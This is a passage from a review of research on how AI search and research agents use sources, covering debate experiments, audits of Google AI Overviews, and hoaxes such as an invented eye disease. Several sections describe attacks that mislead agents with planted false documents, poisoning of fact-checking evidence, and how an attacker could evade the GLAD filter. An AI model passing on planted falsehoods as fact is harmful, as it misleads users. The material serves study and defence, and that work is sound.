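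It is less clear why debate helps. When only the advocates could see the text, judges did better with a debate than with no advocates. When judges had the same information as the advocates, the results were mixed. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore come from the quotations, which tell the judge what is in the story, and less from the arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that giving debaters verified quotations and private access to the truth makes it hard to test everything that theory predicts about debate. Its own experiments kept the debater the same and changed the judge. Human judges corrected themselves but weaker AI judges did not, so success with one kind of judge may not carry over to the other.

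### What a checked quotation guarantees

Checking a quotation against its source confirms that the words appear there in the same order. This rules out invented quotations, but it doesn't establish what the words mean in context.

Suppose an advocate argues that a pilot in a story sabotaged his ship, and quotes him as saying "I cut the fuel line". The quotation is genuine, so software that compares it with the story will approve it, but the next page shows that he confessed to protect his sister. A single advocate can leave that page out. If the judge asks whether the pilot was telling the truth, the advocate may reply with another genuine quotation about how honest he usually is. An opposing advocate can quote the page that was left out.

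This works because the story is fixed and both advocates can read all of it. If the judge hears nothing about a false confession, either the story doesn't contain one or the opponent overlooked it. The story also determines what happened in it, so nobody has to ask whether the author got the facts wrong. Of the two conditions for getting from support to truth, the experiments assume reliability and test how well an opponent can supply completeness.

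On the web, neither advocate can read everything, and pages appear, change and disappear, so an opponent's failure to object is much weaker evidence that no relevant page has been left out. Even if the opponent finds a contrary page, the judge must still decide which page to believe, and the software will approve accurate quotations from both. It would also approve an accurate quotation from a page that one of the advocates wrote.

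## Experiments with false evidence and with information about sources

In the debate experiments, researchers assumed that the source was right. Other researchers place a false document among the material an AI system reads and count how often the falsehood reaches the user. Some then test whether telling the system something about the publisher helps.

### One misleading document

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes a way to mislead an AI agent using only information, without giving it any instructions. In prompt injection, a better-known attack, someone hides a command in a web page, such as an order to send money, and defences look for hidden commands. An attack by content might instead be a page that offers airline tickets and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The same wording could describe a bargain or a scam, depending on whether the promise is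 true.

Schlichtkrull measured the danger with 60 fictional scenarios, ten each about charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each one, a search has returned a misleading document, and a model working as a research assistant decides whether to include it in a summary for the user. Schlichtkrull tested 19 models, which included between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. They included documents about fake charities most often, 99.5% of the time on average.

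Schlichtkrull then repeated the test, giving the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table gives the share of misleading documents that four of the models passed on.

| | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
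| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The warning about the source worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models. One possible reason is that a fact-check leaves the model with two conflicting statements, while a warning indicates which one may be unreliable.

However, the models didn't have to find any of this help, because Schlichtkrull wrote it, made sure it was correct and gave it to them. A real agent would have to become suspicious, search, and recognise the right refutation. Schlichtkrull notes that the best fact-checking systems of the time judged only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly. If GPT-4.1 found the refutation 60% of the time and found nothing otherwise, it would pass on 63% of the documents (0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 90%) instead of 45%.

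All 60 documents were also misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B may be good at using fact-checks, or it may reject any document that comes with a criticism.

### Newer models that search for themselves

Three experiments from 2026 are closer to real use. The agents do their own searching, and true documents are available alongside the false one.

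In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial web of 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Several independent articles supported each true answer. When the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model did barely more research than before, averaging 6.6 searches and page views per question instead of 6.5. A small sample of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

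*DRNOISE* (2026) makes the false answer even more tempting. One of its 100 questions asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier, but an agent can work out from certificate and delivery records that it was Brindle Components. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The false document, a short review in a trade publication, names Orison Fabrication. The table shows the share of questions that each of three models answered correctly.

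| | Records only | Records and one false document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The models could work out the true answer when the false review was absent. When it was present, they often retrieved true records but still gave the review's answer. This test is harsher than the real web, where the true answer is often written out somewhere too. The size of the loss also depends on the program that runs the model. GPT-5.4 lost 66 points here but 48 in a different research program. Instructions to verify the answer reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

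The third experiment concerns long research reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a language model write documents supporting it. They tested two open-source research programs, each with three models. Without these documents, none of the reports reached the false conclusion. With one document, 54.7% of the reports adopted the false conclusion, and adding four more documents raised this only to 58.3%.

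The document's format and stated source affected how often reports adopted its false conclusion. The rate was 61% when the conclusion came in what looked like a research paper and 37.5% when it came in a social media post. Attributing the paper to an institution of low standing instead of high standing lowered the rate from 61% to 46%. The drop was much larger for Google's Gemini Deep Research, from 54% to 8%. These cues are easy to fake, since anyone can format a page like a research paper and put a prestigious institution's name on it.

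The position of the false document in the search results barely mattered. This counts against Shah and Ozgur's suggestion that models trust whatever comes first, which they hadn't tested with other positions. Timing mattered much more. The rate was 40.5% when the document was there from the start and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report, perhaps because further research gives an agent a chance to find better evidence.

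### Knowing that a document is false and acting on it

Before using any document, Zhu and colleagues asked five models with web search to check it, and kept it only if all five judged it misleading. Three of the five were the models that later ran the research programs. These models had rejected every false document when asked to check it, but they still adopted many of the same documents' conclusions during research.

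*Beyond Belief* (2026) found a similar gap with false notices about matters such as deadlines and payments. Models rated how credible a notice was and could also act on it. They sometimes did what a notice called for despite giving it a low rating, and training or prompting that improved the ratings did not always make the actions safer.

Zhu and colleagues tested two ways to check the agent's findings. They told the agent to treat everything it found as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence confirmed it, and they had a second agent go through the finished report claim by claim. In one of the two research programs, 60% to 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion without these checks. The rates fell to between 37% and 57% with the instruction, and to between 20% and 58% with the second agent. With both, the rate was 15% for the best model but 62% for the worst. The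 second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

### Contaminated collections

A fact-checking program can also go wrong if it is trained on evidence that someone has tampered with. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, using two sets of real claims, one with three possible verdicts and one with six. For each training claim, a language model wrote five fluent but false sentences that supported a wrong verdict. For the true claim that Amazon had asked the public for donations towards sick pay, for example, it wrote that internal audits had found no record of such a campaign.

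These sentences made up 3.1% of the first collection and 7.4% of the second, but the search step often picked them because they were written to match particular claims. In the worst case, they made up 35% of the retrieved evidence.

The researchers also tested three filters, including their own, GLAD. Each filter cuts 20 retrieved sentences to ten. GLAD gives a sentence a higher suspicion score if its meaning and vocabulary differ from those of the other 19, then drops the ten with the highest scores. The table shows F1 (out of 100), averaged over five runs with one of the two search models, and the share of false sentences each filter removed.

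| | Three verdicts | Six verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean evidence | 57.4 | 26.6 |
| Contaminated, no filter | 53.3 | 13.3 |
| RAGDefender | 53.3 (removed 29%) | 13.7 (removed 38%) |
| TrustRAG | 56.3 (removed 72%) | 22.6 (removed 54%) |
| GLAD | 56.3 (removed 86%) | 23.9 (removed 70%) |

Adding false sentences to the evidence did little harm when there were three possible verdicts, but with six it halved the score, to about what guessing would achieve. GLAD recovered most of the loss, and with clean evidence it changed the score by about one point at most. However, dropping ten of 20 sentences at random would remove half of the false ones on average, so removing 70% is only 20 points better than chance. RAGDefender did worse than chance.

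The false sentences were only in the training evidence, and the test evidence was clean. The drop therefore shows the effect of learning from false evidence. A well-trained program that is given false evidence later might do better or worse. The false sentences were also written without knowledge of GLAD, and Qazi and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew about the filter could choose vocabulary that blends in.

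GLAD relies on most of the retrieved evidence being genuine. If most of the sentences were false, the true ones would look out of place.

### Background checks on publishers

The source warnings in Schlichtkrull's experiment are short versions of what researchers call a media background check, a description of a publisher's history, ownership, funding, political leanings and record with fact-checkers. Volunteers at the American organisation Media Bias/Fact Check write such descriptions by hand. Their entry on the Canadian site Rebel News, for example, covers who founded it, how it makes money and how it uses emotional wording to favour the right, and lists claims that fact-checkers have rejected.

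Programs can write these checks too. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026), in *MEDIAREF*, use this procedure:

1. A language model writes down what it already knows about the outlet.
2. A search finds documents about topics such as the outlet's funding and history. A smaller model picks out passages that answer questions such as "How is it funded?"
3. The language model adds the new information to its draft, one passage at a time.

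Earlier versions depended on paid web searches, whose results change from month to month, so other researchers couldn't repeat an experiment exactly. MEDIAREF replaces the live search with a fixed collection of 21,921 documents about 200 outlets. The collection includes the pages that the volunteers cited in their checks, so they have already done some of the hardest searching.

The documents helped less than one might expect. GPT-4o mini's checks agreed with 28.3% of the facts in the volunteers' versions when it wrote from memory and 29.9% when it used the collection. The share of facts on which the two versions disagreed went from 8.3% to 9.0%. (This is another test of support, with the volunteers' version as the source.)

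Checks on local newspapers were particularly uninformative. Of 34 checks on local outlets, 71% scored no more than 1 out of 3 for how informative they were about credibility. One check cited the lack of any public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing a fact-check. Such a lack is a good sign if fact-checkers watch an outlet closely, but it is nearly worthless as evidence if they have never looked at it.

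### Do background checks help when sources conflict?

For *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had retired from the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that he had, and the BBC contradicted it.

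The researchers gave models the most relevant paragraphs and asked whether each claim was true. They tried three ways of using Media Bias/Fact Check's information: removing pages from low-rated sources, moving paragraphs from well-rated sources up the list, and attaching the source's background check to each paragraph. They also tried a method that ignored information about the sources, in which the model answered from each paragraph separately and they took a majority vote. F1 here gives equal weight to true and false claims.

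| | Llama 3.1, accuracy | Llama 3.1, F1 | Mistral, accuracy | Mistral, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source information | 71.4 | 66.1 | 77.6 | 70.8 |
| Remove low-rated sources | 71.5 | 66.3 | 77.7 | 71.0 |
| Rank by rating | 67.8 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 67.8 |
| Attach background checks | 73.2 | 68.0 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| Majority vote | 79.9 | 46.0 | 79.5 | 45.8 |

Attaching the checks added about two points, removing sources had almost no effect, and ranking by rating made the results worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a trustworthy page may have little to do with the claim, and that a single score loses most of what a written description contains.

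The majority vote has the highest accuracy, but 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. The vote did little more than answer "no", which is why its F1 is so low.

The two-point gain is small next to the effect of the warnings in Schlichtkrull's experiment, where every misleading document came with a warning written for it. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources in this experiment as unreliable, so following its ratings perfectly would not have helped a model identify most of them. Four researchers who tried 20 of the claims also gained almost nothing from the checks, scoring 49% without them and 50% with them.

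### Source ratings or agreement?

When sources conflict, a checker can trust the ones with the best ratings or count how many independent sources agree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which approach language models tend to take. They gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, building or company, with each table attributed to an invented source, and measured how likely each model was to choose each answer. Most of the models tended to choose answers from government agencies over those from newspapers, and answers from either over those from private individuals and social media users.

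The models' preference for governments over social media was easy to reverse. When the researchers added a second copy of the social media table under another user's name, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. They also switched when the second copy came from the same user, which adds no evidence. But when one table named both users as its source, the models kept the government's answer. The models were responding to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of users named as sources.

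Telling the models that repetition shouldn't affect the answer helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and also telling it to consider credibility, removed up to 79% of the effect. These models had to answer without reasoning, so a model that reasons first may be harder to fool.

More sources don't always help, even when they don't repeat one another. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, searched Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for both a claim and its opposite. Merging the results from all three raised the largest Llama model's accuracy on AVeriTeC's claims from 44% with Google alone to 57%. On a set of political claims, merging lowered accuracy from 42% to 32%, probably because medical abstracts contain little about politics.

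Some arithmetic shows how ratings and agreement can work together. Suppose a well-rated newspaper is right 95% of the time and reports that a factory has closed. Several little-known sites, each right 70% of the time, report that it is still open. If the reader had no idea beforehand, the probability that the factory is open is:

| Sites reporting that it is open | If they are independent | If all copied one of them |
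|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 40% | 11% |
| 4 | 61% | 11% |
| 5 | 78% | 11% |

A checker that used only ratings would side with the newspaper in every row. One that only counted would side with the sites as soon as there were two of them, copies or not. Both methods therefore fail in cases that come up often:

| | Ratings alone | Counting alone | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable outlet makes a mistake | Accept the mistake | Reject it, if enough others have looked into the matter | A correction, or the records behind the report |
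| An unknown site is right | Ignore the site | Outvote it | The evidence the site gives |
| Many sites copy one false report | Reject it if the sites have poor records, but not if reputable outlets copied it | Accept it | Tracing the copies to the original |

An unknown site is the hardest source to judge. A local paper may be the only one that sent a reporter to a council meeting, and a background check on it will probably turn up little. A filter like GLAD would tend to remove its account because it differs from the others. The checker has to look at the evidence behind the account, for instance by reading the minutes of the meeting. The agents in *DRNOISE* needed to check the delivery records in the same way, but mostly didn't.

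In Shah and Ozgur's artificial web, several independent articles stated the truth and only one stated the falsehood, so a checker could have identified the truth by seeing which version most articles agreed on. On the real web, a checker would first have to find out which articles are independent. Similar wording can reveal a copy, but a site that rewrites a story in its own words looks like an independent source, and a language model can now do that rewriting in seconds.

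## Audits of AI search tools and cases of false sources

Laboratory tests show that one false document can mislead an AI system, but they don't measure how closely everyday products follow their sources. Google's AI Overviews are probably the most widely used of these products, and Google reports more than two billion users. They are short answers, written by Google's Gemini model, that appear above the ordinary search results and link to web pages. Two research groups audited them in 2026. One found that the cited pages supported 89% of what it checked, and the other found about 57%.

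### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States in March and April 2026. About half were about sports. An overview appeared for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into short factual claims and compared every claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited. This gave 98,020 verdicts:

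| Verdict | Share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The pages clearly support it | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| The pages support it in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave this time for 2025) |
| The pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gave 2023) |
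| A page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it was due to loop around the Moon without entering orbit) |
| No page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues report as unsupported. (The shares in the table add up to slightly more because of rounding.) Some of these claims may be true, since AXS could have been selling tickets even if no cited page mentioned it.

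The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. The researchers didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages and notices of school closures also changed before the researchers could read them. Grok's verdicts on support seem to have been accurate, because two people who rechecked 100 of them agreed with 98.

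*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) covers only health. In September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set of realistic health conversations, and received an AI overview for 3,481 of them. The overviews contained 24,060 statements, but the researchers could check only about half. Of all the statements, 21% were factual but had no citation, 18% were headings or conversational remarks, and 11% cited at least one page that the researchers couldn't open and had no support in the pages they could.

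HallOumi, a program trained to compare statements with documents, then checked the remaining 12,175 statements. In one case, a parent had asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

HallOumi accepted 47.1% of the statements, but it was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, people found support for 67. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67 (76.1%) and three of the other 33 (9.1%). If *p* is the share of statements that people would accept, HallOumi should accept

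0.761·*p* + 0.091·(1 − *p*)

Setting this equal to 0.471 gives *p* ≈ 0.567, the corrected rate that Agnoli and colleagues report. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%.

### Why the rates differ

Health was the topic with the highest support in the audit by Xu and colleagues, at 94.8%, although this figure comes from only 74 overviews. This counts against the explanation that health questions are harder than questions about sports. The HealthBench questions were longer and more complex than a typical search, which probably matters a little, since HallOumi accepted 52% of statements in answers to the simplest questions and 46% in answers to the most complex.

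Differences in method probably explain much more:

- Grok could find support for a claim on any page that the overview cited. HallOumi looked only at the pages cited for the particular statement.
- Grok judged claims that each contained one fact, while HallOumi judged whole statements. If a statement contains three facts, and each has an 89% chance of support independently of the others, all three have support only 70% of the time.
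- Xu and colleagues told Grok to leave out advice, instructions and recommendations when it listed the claims. Much of a health answer is advice. Grok would have skipped the instruction to keep the child awake.
- HallOumi is a strict checker, and the correction for this relies on 100 statements.

The two rates therefore measure different things. The first audit's rate applies to whether a fact appears anywhere in an overview's sources, but a reader who opens the link next to a piece of medical advice can expect a result closer to the second.

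### Which pages the overviews cite

The audits also seem to disagree about the quality of the sources. Xu and colleagues found that overviews cite more credible websites than the ordinary results on the same page. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cite somewhat worse pages, with more from commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline and fewer from government sites and academic hospitals.

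Most of this disagreement comes from what each group counted as the ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues used the first five, because people seldom read further. Xu and colleagues' main comparison used every link on the first page. There were about 32 of these on average, and half led to social media and similar platforms. When Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with fewer links, the overviews lost their advantage. The table gives average credibility scores, where 1 is the highest. (The overviews' scores change slightly because each row covers a different set of searches.)

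| Ordinary results included | Sites cited by overviews | Sites in the ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

With five links, the two audits nearly agree. The remaining difference may come from how they measured quality. Xu and colleagues scored websites using expert and public ratings of news sites, and 40% of the overviews' citations had no score. Agnoli and colleagues scored individual pages on criteria such as whether they name a qualified author, list references, give dates and disclose funding. The ordinary results did better on four of their six measures, but the differences were small.

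Xu and colleagues also conclude that source quality and support are largely independent, so citing better websites would not by itself fix unsupported claims. But they don't report a correlation between the two, and their averages by topic suggest some relation. The five topics with the highest support (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) all had source scores above the overall average, though three were only slightly above it. Technology, shopping, and jobs and education were among the topics with the lowest support, and their source scores were below average. This is weak evidence of a relation, because part of the low support in those three topics came from pages that changed before the researchers read them.

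### Support and accuracy in health answers

Agnoli and colleagues could measure accuracy separately from support because physicians had written criteria for a good answer to each HealthBench question. An answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to judge which criteria each overview met. On 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, the model agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other.

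The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. For 2,065 of them, the physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim that the answer should avoid, and 22% of these overviews made such a claim. One example was advice to have blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

An overview's share of supported statements told the researchers almost nothing about its score. The rank correlation was 0.01, both for accuracy alone and for accuracy and completeness together. Overviews with no citations at all scored about the same as those with citations, 40% against 39%. Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations:

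1. The cited pages may be out of date, or may not give the advice that physicians agree on.
2. Gemini may write mostly from what it learned in training, so the pages it retrieves make little difference.
3. Gemini may write an answer first and then find pages that match it.

If the first explanation is right, an overview can repeat its sources correctly and still be wrong because the sources are unreliable. Under the other two explanations, the citations have little to do with how Gemini produced the answer, which is what Wallat and colleagues suspected of Command-R+. The similar scores with and without citations fit these two better, although Gemini may also have used web pages that it didn't cite. Agnoli and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right unless they compare the overviews with answers that Gemini writes without searching.

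Part of the result may also come from what the two scores measure. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for leaving out something the physicians wanted, and only 11% were for stating something wrong. A support score covers only what an answer contains, so an overview could get a perfect one and still lose most of the accuracy points. The support scores were also noisy, because an overview had only 3.5 checkable statements on average and HallOumi's judgments differed from people's on about one in five. This noise can hide a real relation, and a weak one, with a correlation of 0.06, did appear on shorter questions.

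The correlation therefore doesn't rule out that supported statements are more likely to be true than unsupported ones. Amani and colleagues compared individual claims in ChatGPT's answers and found that supported ones scored higher for factuality. But Agnoli and colleagues' result does show that nobody should use an overview's support rate to judge how good its medical advice is.

### Research agents that search for longer

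Some AI systems run dozens of searches and then write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 language models as research agents of this kind, using questions from a set of 130. For each sentence and cited page, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. They call the last check "Fact Check" and its result "factual accuracy", but it compares the sentence only with the cited page, so it measures support.

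| | Link opens | Page is on the topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and glances at the pages is applying only the first two tests, which nearly every citation passes. For GPT-5 Mini, more than half of the citations that pass both would turn out not to support the sentences they are attached to.

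Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. The table shows how often the cited page supported the facts.

| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model with more material to combine attributes facts to the wrong pages.

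The method may account for some of the fall. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model that has read more pages writes longer passages between citations, or combines several pages in one sentence and cites only one, more sentences will fail even if nothing in them is wrong.

A fall in support also doesn't mean that the reports became less accurate. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and more searching gives an agent more chances to find a correction. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a false document did much less harm when the agent found it early and kept researching than when the agent found it just before writing its report. A long search could therefore improve a report's accuracy while making its citations worse.

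### Support from credible sources

The audits so far either scored the quality of sources separately from whether they supported the answer, or did not score quality at all. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* describes an audit from the second half of 2025 that combined the two. The researchers chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, about health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They put each claim to four chatbots in six ways, three worded as if by someone checking the claim and three as if by someone who believed it.

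They then split the answers into short statements and had a language model judge whether the cited pages supported each one. They rated the pages mainly using Media Bias/Fact Check. The experiments on conflicting evidence also used its descriptions of publishers.

| Statements supported by | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cited page | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
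| A page from a credible site | 77.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 71.6% |
| A page from a site with a bad rating | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Requiring a credible site lowered GPT-5's score by nine points. Sites with bad ratings accounted for little of this drop, most of which seems to come from sites with no rating. The drop was largest for local claims, where GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 64%. Many of the unrated sites could be good local newspapers, so the middle row probably underestimates how often the answers had reliable support.

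A few answers were also far worse than the average of about 1%. When Qwen Chat cited at least one badly rated site, such sites supported about 60% of the answer's factual statements. A reader who checked one of these answers against its sources would have found that most of it matched.

When the wording of the question made the user seem to believe the claim, 2.7% of the rated sites that GPT-4o cited were badly rated, compared with 1.8% when the user seemed to be checking it. GPT-5 cited credible sites more often in the 58 conversations where it switched to a slower reasoning mode (86% of rated sites, against 70% in the rest). The model itself controlled the switching, though, so the questions in the two groups may have differed.

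This audit comes closer to measuring truth than one that checks only whether sources support claims, but it still rates whole websites rather than what they published about each claim.

### An invented disease

In a few cases, the person who wrote a false web page has explained how the falsehood got from the page into an answer, a detail that averages don't show.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens, to show her students where language models get their information. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers not yet peer reviewed) about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

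She made the papers easy to recognise as fakes. She told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the main author's name means "the Lying Loser" and that he worked at a university that doesn't exist. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. Some of the questions named the disease, which makes the mistake easier because hardly anyone else had written about it. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots' first answers were common problems such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot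 of time in front of a screen.

Osmanovic Thunström had designed the test around training data, much of which is copied automatically from the web. She thought some filter would keep the preprints out and was surprised when the chatbots picked them up. However, the answers appeared within a few months, so chatbots that could search the web may have found the preprints that way.

An answer that cited one of the preprints would have had a working link to a page on the topic, and it would have passed a test of support because the paper did describe a condition caused by blue light. A checker that read the whole paper would have rejected it, since the paper stated that it was invented. Looking up the author's university would also have exposed it. These checks would have worked only because Osmanovic Thunström wanted people to be able to catch her. Someone trying to deceive would leave out the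 jokes and name a real university, and the checker would then need evidence from elsewhere, such as patients or doctors who had come across the disease.

### A hot-dog champion

In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It ranked him first, based on a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

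According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled, and the other chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, which seemed to stop these warnings. The line was not evidence that the contest was real, because he could have written it either way.

Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later, invented contest in Paris. The chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. This doesn't mean that the chatbot had become better at spotting invented contests, since it still accepted Germain's invented one. Germain thinks he won because more pages mentioned him.

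Germain's article does put him first, so it would pass a test of support, but it fails once someone asks who wrote it and what he gains from it. Companies use the same method to sell things. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant quoted by Futurism, describes how a business can publish a list of the best products with its own at number one and expect Google and ChatGPT to cite it. The web address shows the author's interest, so a checker could catch many of these cases by discounting any page on which a company ranks itself. A company that pays someone else to publish the list would be harder to catch.

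### False sources that gain support from others

Both false stories became harder to reject once other people had written about them. A peer-reviewed paper cited one of Osmanovic Thunström's preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She believes this made the chatbots treat the disease as even more credible. A chatbot could now cite a peer-reviewed journal, and a check that rated only the publisher would probably have accepted the citation. But if the paper's authors knew of the disease only from the preprint, their paper added no evidence that it exists. A checker would have to trace the reference back to the preprint to discover this.

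After the chatbots repeated Germain's false article, he reported their mistake on the BBC's website. The BBC article made clear that the ranking was false, but it also put his name and the contest on one of the best-known news sites in the world, which Germain suspects helped him stay ahead of Notopoulos. A system that mainly counts how many pages mention something would treat the BBC article as further confirmation, even though a checker that read it would learn that the contest was invented.

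Circular citation is the complete form of this problem, in which a source ends up supporting itself. Suppose someone adds a false middle name to a politician's Wikipedia article. A newspaper copies the name into a profile, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the newspaper as the source. The name passes a check of whether the source supports it, and also a check of the publisher, since the newspaper has a good reputation. Counting sources doesn't help either, because there appear to be two. Wikipedia's edit history reveals the error by showing that the name was in the article before the newspaper printed it. Wikipedia bans citing copies of itself, but the ban doesn't help much here because newspapers rarely mention where they found a middle name.

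Publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop AI models from repeating false claims. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. More than one gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published articles on those claims.

### Propaganda sites in chatbot answers

Germain published one page as a demonstration. A government could publish the same falsehood on many sites at once, so that a search finds many sources that appear to agree. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* cites a 2025 report by Sadeghi and Blachez that Russian propaganda had reached Western AI systems in this way, and its own audit found some signs of it. In answers about the war in Ukraine, the four chatbots cited around 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of which had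 ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda.

The same audit gives reasons to doubt that such sites influence the answers much. On this topic, badly rated sites made up a small share of the rated sources that each chatbot cited, from 1.5% for Perplexity to 4.6% for GPT-4o. They supported an even smaller share of statements, from 0.2% for Qwen Chat to 3.2% for GPT-4o. These figures should be higher than in ordinary use, because all 20 claims about the war came from Russian disinformation campaigns. A chatbot may also cite a propaganda site to tell the user that the site's claim is false.

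It is also unclear whether a deliberate effort to influence AI systems caused the citations. When a false story starts on propaganda sites, they may be the only sites that discuss it in detail until a fact-checker takes it up, so a search for the story would find them even if nobody was trying to influence AI systems. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask AI systems about subjects that reputable outlets cover heavily. If the answers cited propaganda sites there too, a deliberate effort would be the likelier cause. If those sites appeared only for obscure stories, a lack of other pages would explain most of the citations.

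A claim passes a test of support if the cited source contains it, even when that source is a propaganda site. It also passes a count of the sites reporting it if the propaganda network has copied the story widely enough. Checking the publisher catches a known outlet like News Pravda, but a new web address has no rating. The checker then has to trace the story to its first appearance, as with any widely copied report.

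### How often this happens

None of these cases shows how often chatbots repeat false sources. Osmanovic Thunström and Germain became known because their tests worked, and people seldom publicize tests that fail. Notopoulos did, but only because she was trying to beat someone who had succeeded. Both successful tests also used subjects that no other pages covered, whereas a false page about the capital of France would have to compete with millions of true ones.

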